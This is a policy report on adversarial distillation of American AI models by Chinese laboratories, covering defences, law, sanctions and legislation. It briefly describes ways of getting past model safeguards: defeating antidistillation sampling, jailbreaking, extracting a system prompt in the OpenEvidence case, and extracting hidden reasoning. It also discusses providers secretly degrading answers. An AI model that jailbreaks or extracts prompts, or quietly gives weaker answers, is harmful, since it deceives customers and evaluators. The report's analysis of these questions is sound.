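Later variants train the teacher to write text that is hard to learn from, rewrite its reasoning after generation, or apply a learned adjustment to its logits. According to Libon and colleagues, researchers have mostly tested these defences against a passive attacker, who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back.

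Libon and colleagues repeated the original experiment with more capable attackers. Ordinary cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. Sending more queries per question reduced the loss to a few percent at the weaker settings. Adding prefill nearly eliminated the loss at every setting that kept the teacher reasonably accurate.

It is realistic to assume that users will send extra queries when a defence makes the teacher model less accurate. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, a customer who retries until the answer is right will need 1.43 attempts on average instead of 1.11, or about 29% more. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the customer can recognise a right answer. A distiller who does the same faces the same increase, so part of the defence's effect is to make everyone send more queries for each right answer.

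Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students exposed to the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a normally distilled student and did better than a model that had skipped distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but only because it made the teacher very inaccurate. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

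Providers may prefer to interfere with particular kinds of data. According to an analysis that Libon and colleagues cite, leaked Claude Code source code showed that the API silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions. A student model trained on copied sessions could learn to call tools that don't exist. This would harm an honest customer's answers less than changing every token, but the customer still wouldn't know.

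### Secretly altered answers

In a September 2026 advisory, the security agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make distillation less rewarding. They suggest reducing the depth of the model's reasoning or sending the request to a weaker model, CyberInsider reports. The agencies want companies to do this without telling the user (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*).

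The argument for secrecy is that distillers can learn from an open refusal which requests to change or which account to abandon. If the provider secretly alters its answers instead, they might spend months training on bad data. But the advisory itself describes Chinese companies as having "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting such countermeasures. A large distiller can compare answers from many accounts and notice when some get worse, which an ordinary customer with one account usually can't do.

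The agencies' summary refers to "suspected" distillation, while the more detailed advice limits giving worse answers to high-confidence cases. Even with that limit, a large provider with a low error rate could give worse answers to thousands of honest customers. A customer who gets an error message can appeal or use another model, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may put faulty code into a product or conclude that the model isn't very good.

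Evaluators are especially at risk of receiving secretly weakened answers because their tests can look like distillation. If that happened, they would publish scores for a weaker model than the one most customers use. In a test for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws, this would make the model look safer than it is. Providers could reduce this risk by exempting known evaluators, but researchers would then need the provider's permission to get reliable results.

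In June 2026, three months before the agencies recommended secret changes, Anthropic announced hidden safeguards to make Claude Fable 5 less effective for people developing competing models. It estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic and contrasted them with its visible safeguard against distillation (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers objected that hidden changes could corrupt their evaluations. Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly redirect the affected requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

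Visibly switching a flagged account to a weaker model seems better in most cases than secretly altering the answers it receives. A distiller still can't get the strongest model's answers, and a wrongly flagged customer at least knows what happened. Secret alteration is easier to defend when other evidence has already tied the account to a distillation campaign, but at that point the provider could simply close the account.

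### What a useful answer gives away

No change to the output can remove all the training signal from a useful answer. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. A student model can learn from the same steps that help the mathematician understand the proof, so leaving some out would make the proof less useful to both.

Even a final answer without the reasoning behind it has some value to a developer training a student model. Suppose the student solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but the developer may not know which attempt is right. The teacher's answer lets the developer identify it, and reinforcement learning can then make that kind of attempt more likely. Hiding the teacher's reasoning makes the developer do more of the work and use more computing power, but the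 provider can't hide the answer from a paying customer.

A provider can refuse to answer questions on a whole subject. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a rival developer that failed to collect cybersecurity training data from Fable 5 because the model's safeguards blocked such queries. This is reasonable when the answers themselves could be dangerous, but a provider could hardly refuse questions about programming or mathematics, since many of its customers are paying for those answers.

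Javaheri and colleagues recommend more work on defences that consider many related queries together. An attacker learns little about how to build a good mathematical model from one proof but much more from 100,000, which is more than most honest customers need. To limit how much an attacker collects in total, a provider has to recognise, while a campaign is still running, that thousands of accounts belong to it. Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许, but an attacker with a supply of new accounts can still collect a lot of data.

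## What existing law allows companies and governments to do

A Chinese AI laboratory barred from using Claude might train a model on Claude's answers that it bought from a proxy account network using false names. US law would give Anthropic several possible claims, but most would work better against the network than against the laboratory. The US government has broader powers, because some of its sanctions don't require proof that the laboratory took anything Anthropic owned.

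### Breach of the terms of service

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that most US courts hold that people who use a website accept its terms if the site displays them clearly. In this case the network, not the laboratory, accepted the terms, and a contract binds only its parties. *AI distillation and the law* (Monash Lens) identifies this as a problem when access runs through layers of accounts. Anthropic could argue that the network acted as the laboratory's agent, or that the laboratory induced the network to break its contract. Both arguments need evidence of what the network and the laboratory agreed, and both would be weak against a laboratory that only bought old transcripts.

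Even a claim against the network could fail. Federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, but courts disagree about whether this rule applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright, and many courts have followed it. Another appeals court took the opposite view in 2022, in a case where the lyrics website Genius had sued Google for breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions of songs. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court held that it could not use its terms to control their copying. Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly the same situation.

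A 2024 ruling from the federal trial court for Northern California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is also discouraging for them. The social network X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Judge William Alsup ruled that X was trying to create a private copyright system through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users, and contrasted these with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. By that reasoning, Anthropic's contract with a large business would be easier to enforce than terms a reseller accepts with a click. Anthropic could also point out that X's posts were public, while Claude's answers go only to the customer who asked.

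If Anthropic won, it would still have to prove its loss and collect the money. The network may have paid the normal price for the answers, so the loss would mainly be future sales to the laboratory's customers, which are hard to estimate. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments, beginning with one in Wuhan in 2017, but they can refuse if enforcement would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Anthropic would have a better chance of collecting from a company with property in the United States.

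### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The lawyer Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a frontier model's weights comfortably meet this definition. The model's answers are a harder case because the provider sells them to the public. The Act also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made.

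The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held that taking so many quotes by bot could be an improper way to acquire the database behind them, even though each quote was public. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to adversarial distillation. Sokhansanj (*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, 2026) regards *Compulife* as the outer limit of trade-secret law, partly because it concerned a proprietary database.

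Sokhansanj has the better argument about ordinary answers. Compulife's database existed before anyone copied it, and enough quotes would reproduce a valuable part of it. Claude's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and a student model trained on them has different weights from Claude's. Anthropic would have to persuade a court that an ability, such as skill at programming, is a secret that customers can take by watching the model work.

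Providers would have a stronger claim over hidden reasoning traces, because they deliberately keep these from customers. Sokhansanj agreed in July 2026 that full traces would change the case, but saw no evidence that distillers were getting them. In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had reduced the extraction of Claude's reasoning, which implies that distillers had been getting some of it.

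The laboratory would be liable for buying stolen traces only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the network had obtained them improperly. The Act counts misrepresentation as improper, so false accounts would help Anthropic prove that the network obtained the traces improperly. The laboratory could also say that it used the answers only to check its own model's work, not to train it. Tishler points out that the two practices look similar from outside because both involve sending many structured queries and saving the results.

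### Copyright

Copyright is a poor basis for a claim because a model's answers may belong to nobody. The US Copyright Office requires a human author and will not register text that a machine produced without a person's creative control. OpenAI's terms give its customers whatever rights it has in the output. Anthropic's terms do the same for customers who obey them, so the network might not receive any rights, but Anthropic probably has none to withhold. Distillation doesn't copy the model's weights, and Henderson and Lemley argue that the weights may not qualify for copyright either, because an automated process sets them.

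The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A provider might argue that a model's refusals are such a lock, but the Copyright Office has concluded that getting around them does not violate this rule. Patents are not an easy alternative, and according to Sokhansanj, the leading American developers haven't claimed that distillation infringes patents.

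### Unauthorised access to a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows criminal charges and, in some cases, private lawsuits against anyone who enters a computer without authorisation or "exceeds authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. His improper purpose did not matter, because the Act covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits.

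A customer who breaks Anthropic's rule against distillation is in much the same position as that officer. The false accounts are different, because they concern who may enter at all. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website to extract protected records. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), another appeals court found a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. These cases suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on how the network got in:

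| Source of the answers | Likely strength of a claim under the Act |
|---|---|
| Stolen API keys or another customer's login | Strong |
| New accounts opened after the provider had banned the same people | Fairly strong |
| Paid accounts under false names, with no earlier ban | Uncertain |
| Transcripts bought from a reseller | Weak against the buyer, unless it helped plan the access |

The third row is uncertain because the Supreme Court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to put a computer off limits or a technical barrier is required. Anthropic bans customers in China through a written rule, backed by technical checks. Jailbreaking adds little to a hacking claim. Henderson and Lemley think it is a stretch to call someone a hacker for rephrasing a question until a model answers it.

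The Act also covers conspiracy, so prosecutors could charge a laboratory that had arranged the break-in, but they would probably struggle to arrest anyone. Maldonado writes in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that such prosecutions are often unenforceable when the defendants are abroad, especially in China.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear not to have sued any of the companies they accuse of distillation, and as of May 2026 Tishler knew of no published court decision on distillation. The nearest cases concern OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI model answers doctors' questions. In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, for trade-secret theft, computer fraud, breach of contract, unfair competition and violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It accused Pathway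 of impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get access, then using dozens of prompts to make the model reveal how it worked, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). The main target was the system prompt, so even this case was more about copying a product's instructions than training on its answers.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret and that the computer-fraud law did not cover a public website. Pathway also argued that prompting a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra. No court ruled on this defence. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit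 After Acquisition* (2025)). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, which had already asked a judge to dismiss that suit as an attempt to "stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement.

Another reason for large AI developers to avoid court is that they have collected much of their own training data from websites whose terms may forbid it. If a developer persuaded a judge that such terms are enforceable against a distiller, website owners could use the ruling against that developer. Henderson and Lemley suggest this may explain why Google had not sued the companies reported to be copying videos from YouTube.

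### Sanctions and criminal charges available now

The government can act even if the provider doesn't sue. The table sets out the main existing powers and what officials have to show.

| Power | What officials have to show | Trade secret needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | Someone took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | Yes |
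| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Someone took a trade secret for another's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this would injure its owner | Yes |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | A foreign person knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets that poses a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy | Yes |
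| Executive Order 13694, as amended | A foreign person misappropriated intellectual property or confidential business information by computer for commercial gain, or knowingly used it, in a way that threatens the same interests | No |
| Entity List (15 C.F.R. § 744.11) | Specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that an entity has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so | No |

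The two criminal offences have the same weakness as Anthropic's own trade-secret claim, and prosecutors must also prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. But they can charge an attempt, so a failed campaign to obtain hidden reasoning traces might be enough. To prove economic espionage, they would also need to link the campaign to the Chinese state. The security agencies' claim that Beijing probably knew of the campaigns falls well short of showing such a link.

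The 2022 Act requires the president to choose at least five penalties from a list for each company that meets the Act's criteria, though the president can waive them. The list includes blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with it. In March 2026, IAPS recommended considering the Act for use against distillers. It later proposed adding a clause to the House bill that would treat anyone identified under the bill as having taken part in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. This proposal suggests that ordinary distillation does not clearly meet the existing definition.

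Sokhansanj opposes defining distillation as trade-secret theft. If Congress adopted that definition for sanctions, it could carry over to private lawsuits, and AI developers could gain a property right in text they did not write. They could use that right against American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

Executive Order 13694 avoids most of this difficulty. President Obama issued it in 2015 to punish foreign hackers, and the original version covered trade secrets. An amendment in January 2025 extended it to intellectual property and confidential business information. The order also covers people abroad who knowingly use what others have taken, which closely resembles what a laboratory does when it buys answers from a fraudulent network. Lawyers could still dispute whether an answer sold to a customer is confidential, but US courts usually defer to the Treasury on sanctions, so the Treasury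 would have a good chance of defending them.

The Entity List is even easier to use. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to the foreign parties on it, and the Commerce Department often refuses to grant one. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote, without finding that it stole anything. A listing would make it harder for the laboratory to buy advanced chips, but it would do less to stop it from getting answers, since the network would still hide who the customer was.

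The president could also issue a new order aimed at distillation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US blocking sanctions. The president would first have to declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists IEEPA and the Entity List among the powers the government can use against attackers without waiting for the House bill, which would add a formal process for identifying them.

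### Whether rivals may share information about attackers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to warn each other about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But they share only limited information because they are unsure what antitrust law permits.

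US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Sending a rival a list of network addresses used by fraudulent accounts is unlikely to violate it. An agreement among the three companies on which customers to refuse or what to charge them would be much riskier. A shared description of suspicious behaviour that leads all three to close the accounts of the same American start-up falls between these two cases. According to Just Security, narrow security sharing will probably survive the usual test, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. However, cautious company lawyers would have to apply that test case by case, which slows the response to an attack.

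Cybersecurity companies faced the same problem, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Congress then created an antitrust exemption for such sharing in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, most recently extended to 30 September 2026. Even while in force, the exemption did not clearly cover information about distillation, because the Act's definition of a cyber threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Using stolen API keys would probably count as a threat, but heavy use of a properly paid account might not.

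The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. The Just Security article, written by someone who works at the Institute, recommends that Congress then pass a permanent exemption. Sokhansanj also supports a narrow exemption. IAPS wants the government to study the legal barriers first, including those in privacy law. An exemption limited to technical signs of fraud seems reasonable, provided that each company still decides for itself whom to serve. Otherwise it could help the largest developers shut out smaller competitors.

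### The objection about the laboratories' own training data

Critics say American developers cannot fairly complain, because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York, according to Computer Weekly. The owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley have sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million (Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*). American developers also distil one another's models. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

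Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers defend their use of copyrighted books and websites as fair use, an exception that permits some copying without consent, but use contracts to forbid competitors from learning in a similar way from AI-generated answers that probably have no copyright.

One reply is that the problem is how the distillers get access, rather than distillation itself. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* takes this view of Anthropic's complaint against the Chinese laboratories, and assumes that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have done some distillation themselves. Book authors' lawsuit against Anthropic supports the distinction. Judge Alsup, who also decided the Bright Data case, ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic's legal trouble came from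 how it had obtained the books. By the same principle, it could object to stolen API keys and false identities, but it has little reason to call distillation itself theft.

The other reply is that if a distilled model helped a foreign military, the government would have grounds to act regardless of how Anthropic had behaved or what data it had used to train the original model. This argument justifies sanctions better than it justifies new property rights for AI developers, because developers would keep those rights, and the income from them, in disputes unrelated to security.

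## Government action so far and the response from China and other countries

By early December 2026, the US government had publicly accused six Chinese companies of extraction, warned other governments about some of them and begun helping American developers defend themselves. It had apparently not sanctioned any company or put one on the Entity List for extraction. China rejects the accusations and has promised to retaliate if the United States acts on them.

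### The April memorandum

According to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the first major American response to the developers' complaints was National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), dated 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued it to the heads of federal departments and agencies.

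Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, run by foreign entities based mainly in China. He conceded that the resulting models do not fully replicate the originals. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he argued that they let foreign companies release cheaper products that perform about as well on selected benchmarks. He also accepted that legitimate distillation is a valid part of the AI industry.

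He also charged that distillers can use these campaigns to remove a model's security protocols and the mechanisms that keep it "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking". Research gives some support to the security claim, since distillation can weaken a student model's refusals. The neutrality claim is harder to assess. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* argues that the administration uses neutrality to mean its own political messaging.

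The memorandum made four commitments:

- to tell American AI companies which foreign actors are involved and what tactics they use
- to help companies coordinate their defences with one another
- to develop best practices with industry for identifying and countering large-scale distillation
- to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The promise on accountability was the vaguest. Kratsios named no companies and, according to The Next Web, announced no sanctions or listings. IAPS wanted further policy on specific penalties and on the advanced chips that distillers need for training. The promise to help companies coordinate did not solve the antitrust problem, because a White House memorandum cannot change the law.

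Just Security describes the wording on accountability as deliberately open-ended, which leaves officials room to negotiate with Beijing. Sceptics doubted that anything would follow because earlier administrations had achieved little against Chinese theft of intellectual property.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI from threats including "malicious distillation attacks". They may involve sharing intelligence, running joint security exercises and helping companies vet their staff. Trump also told the State Department to write a strategy for working with allies against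 threatening foreign AI, but set no deadline for it. Distillation is a small part of this long order, which mainly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. The order does not mention sanctions.

### Naming the companies

The State Department was more specific than Kratsios. On 24 April, a day after his memorandum, it reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. It also sent a formal message to Beijing.

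Experts quoted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) doubted that the administration would do much before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, scheduled for 14 May. By September, the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

American officials began to threaten penalties openly in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned on 21 July that Chinese AI companies could face sanctions for stealing intellectual property, and the next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Bessent's warning was the more serious threat because the Treasury administers most blocking sanctions, but months passed without any being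 imposed.

The NSA, CISA and FBI took a different approach in their advisory of 8 September, publicly naming six companies they considered responsible for distillation. Governments often respond to hacking this way, and call it attribution. The agencies gave the full registered names of four of the companies and marked the document for unrestricted sharing.

Attribution can make banks, cloud companies and foreign governments more cautious about dealing with a company, and can prepare the public for later penalties. It doesn't freeze the company's property or stop it from buying anything. The advisory also described distillers' tactics and recommended defences, which carried out some of the April commitments.

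However, the agencies' unpublished evidence and mistaken dates give any government that is reluctant to confront China a reason to ask for better proof.

### The record of designations

According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, to the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The government publishes its reasons only when a listing takes effect, so it isn't clear whether distillation was among the grounds for listing DeepSeek.

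Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that no company had gone on the Entity List over distillation as of 15 October. None appears to have done so by early December either. But the United States has restricted two of the six accused companies, or their subsidiaries, for other reasons:

| Company | Measure | Date | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Entity List | January 2025 | Helping to modernise China's military |
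| Alibaba | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | June 2026 | Alleged military links |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore | Entity List | November 2026 | Risk of diverting advanced chips |

Z.AI said in 2025 that its listing had no factual basis. Being on the Pentagon's list keeps Alibaba from getting US defence contracts (ABC News, *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD*, 2026), but it doesn't freeze the company's property.

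In November, two months after the advisory, the Commerce Department listed Apex together with six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based business that officials suspect of routing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Officials cited the risk of chip diversion, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Despite its timing, the listing was not a penalty for distillation. One of the six, Speedmatrix, had reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. The listing could therefore reduce the computing power Alibaba has for training, whether or not it trains on American models' answers.

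A broader Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November, introduced a licensing requirement intended to limit Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. This partly fills the gap IAPS saw in the April memorandum, although the rule applies equally to companies that have never distilled an American model.

Some early evidence suggests that restricting chips and improving developers' defences can slow Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter attributed the model's delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot reportedly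 expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The company has also kept making progress. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let the model match those with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If that is accurate, better engineering has made up for some of what Z.AI lost.

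### Guidance and recommendations

Some proposals in Congress would help companies defend themselves without punishing anyone. A bipartisan bill from October 2026 would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidance on distillation attacks, CyberScoop reported that month. NIST's guidance is usually voluntary, but it could help smaller developers that can't afford their own detection teams, especially if it included a common way to measure false alarms. The House bill would separately require the government to publish best practices, so the two could overlap.

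The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China recommends building American alternatives to Chinese open models, tracking which models American organisations use, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. These recommendations are not binding unless Congress or the administration adopts them.

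The committees gave about five pages to sharing threat information and defence, and about one to penalties. They worried most that American businesses are coming to depend on Chinese models. They compared this with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models may be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

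Penalties for extraction would do little to reduce this dependence in the short term. A sanctioned company might struggle to train its next model, but other companies would still have copies of its earlier open models.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry has responded to the American accusations with denials, counter-accusations and threats. On 27 July, after Bessent's warning, a spokesperson said that US plans to investigate and perhaps sanction Chinese AI companies had no factual or legal basis. According to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), the spokesperson accused American officials of ignoring how close together the release dates of leading Chinese and American models were.

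The ministry apparently meant that Chinese developers had too little time to copy the American models. As with Kimi K3 and Fable, a short gap between releases makes copying during pretraining unlikely but can leave time to copy during fine-tuning. The argument doesn't apply to older American models that had been available for a year or more.

The ministry defended distillation more fully on 9 September, the day after the advisory came out in Washington. In remarks reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said distillation is common and "essentially a neutral technical means" by which models learn from one another. The spokesperson added that American companies use it too, and that some have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry argues that the United States is treating a normal commercial practice as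 aggression because it wants to monopolise computing power and data and suppress competition.

The American security agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate. They object to false accounts, resold access and breaches of terms of service, and the statement Xinhua reported addresses none of these. The ministry called the accusations groundless but also described the conduct as normal. These positions are consistent if the ministry believes that Chinese companies distil only models they have permission to use, but it didn't say so.

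The ministry's legal objection is stronger, since no US court appears to have ruled that distillation without permission is unlawful. But the US government could impose sanctions without such a ruling.

Chinese commentators also see a commercial motive. An analysis published by Fudan University notes that the April memorandum accepts legitimate distillation and takes a softer line on open models, but suggests that its openness has limits. Kratsios had coupled that openness with a promise to help American industry spread its AI around the world. In the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cited experts who warned that politically motivated restrictions would fracture global innovation.

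In July the ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's interests. In September it promised unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies, but it also offered "constructive and professional discussions". China can put strong economic pressure on the United States. During their trade dispute in 2025, for example, it restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The risk of a similar response helps explain why the administration has been slow to list companies such as DeepSeek.

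### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

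These rules would not do much to prevent extraction, because an American developer could still query a closed Chinese model through its API and train on the answers. China is trying to control where its models and the technology behind them go, whereas the American dispute is mostly about who may train on a model's answers.

The controls could matter more for open models if China applied them strictly. The House committees noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, American companies would lose models they now build on. Outside researchers would also find it harder to investigate distillation, because the better tests for identifying which model another was trained on require the trained model's output probabilities. The draft doesn't go that far, and it would simplify licensing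 for open-source exports.

### Other governments

Few other governments have taken a public position on extraction. The EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea do not appear to have accused any company of it, penalised any for it or endorsed the American accusations, despite the State Department's instructions to its diplomats.

No foreign agency joined the three American agencies in issuing the September advisory, although they called for sharing information with allied nations. Allies often sign American statements about Chinese hacking. In August 2025, for example, agencies from 12 other countries, including the UK, Germany and Japan, signed an advisory about Chinese intrusions into telecommunications and other networks. The difference may reflect doubts about the evidence. Other plausible reasons are that the closed models at issue are American, so other countries have less to lose, and that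 their companies can benefit from cheap Chinese models.

Several countries have restricted DeepSeek for reasons other than how it trained its models. Italy's data-protection authority blocked its chatbot in January 2025 over privacy, and Australia banned it from government devices the following month over security.

South-East Asian governments have been more involved in enforcing chip controls. Singaporean officials joined American officials in inspecting Megaspeed, and Malaysia planned to alert its data centres to the companies listed in November. Enforcement could make distillation harder by limiting the chips available for training, but it wouldn't close the false accounts that distillers use to reach American models. Just Security points out that disrupting resellers outside China will require help from the countries where they operate. No government appears to have announced action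 against such a reseller.

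## How the bills in Congress define and identify attackers

Two bills before Congress would have the US government investigate foreign extraction of American closed models, publicly name those responsible and penalise them. The bills' definition of an attack covers both the large campaigns that Anthropic and the security agencies attribute to Chinese laboratories and a foreign student who trains a small model on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms.

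### The path through Congress

Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the first bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The Foreign Affairs Committee amended and unanimously approved it a week later, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it as a separate bill.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a cost estimate from May, projects $35 million in spending through 2031 and extra work equivalent to five full-time employees. These employees would run the platforms for sharing threat information and write the required reports. AI companies and existing intelligence staff would presumably still be responsible for tracing thousands of false accounts. The office expected the bill to affect very few additional people and entities.

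Supporters see the bill partly as a way to protect export controls. In its June endorsement, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), FDD Action argues that the bill would close a loophole that lets China get around the controls on AI chips.

In June, Huizenga also offered the bill as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often try to attach smaller bills to it. Filing the amendment didn't guarantee a vote, because the House Rules Committee limited debate to the amendments on its list. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July.

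Two weeks later, on 5 August, Republicans Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott and Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Senate. It went to the Banking Committee, which Scott chairs, and the Senate record lists no later action.

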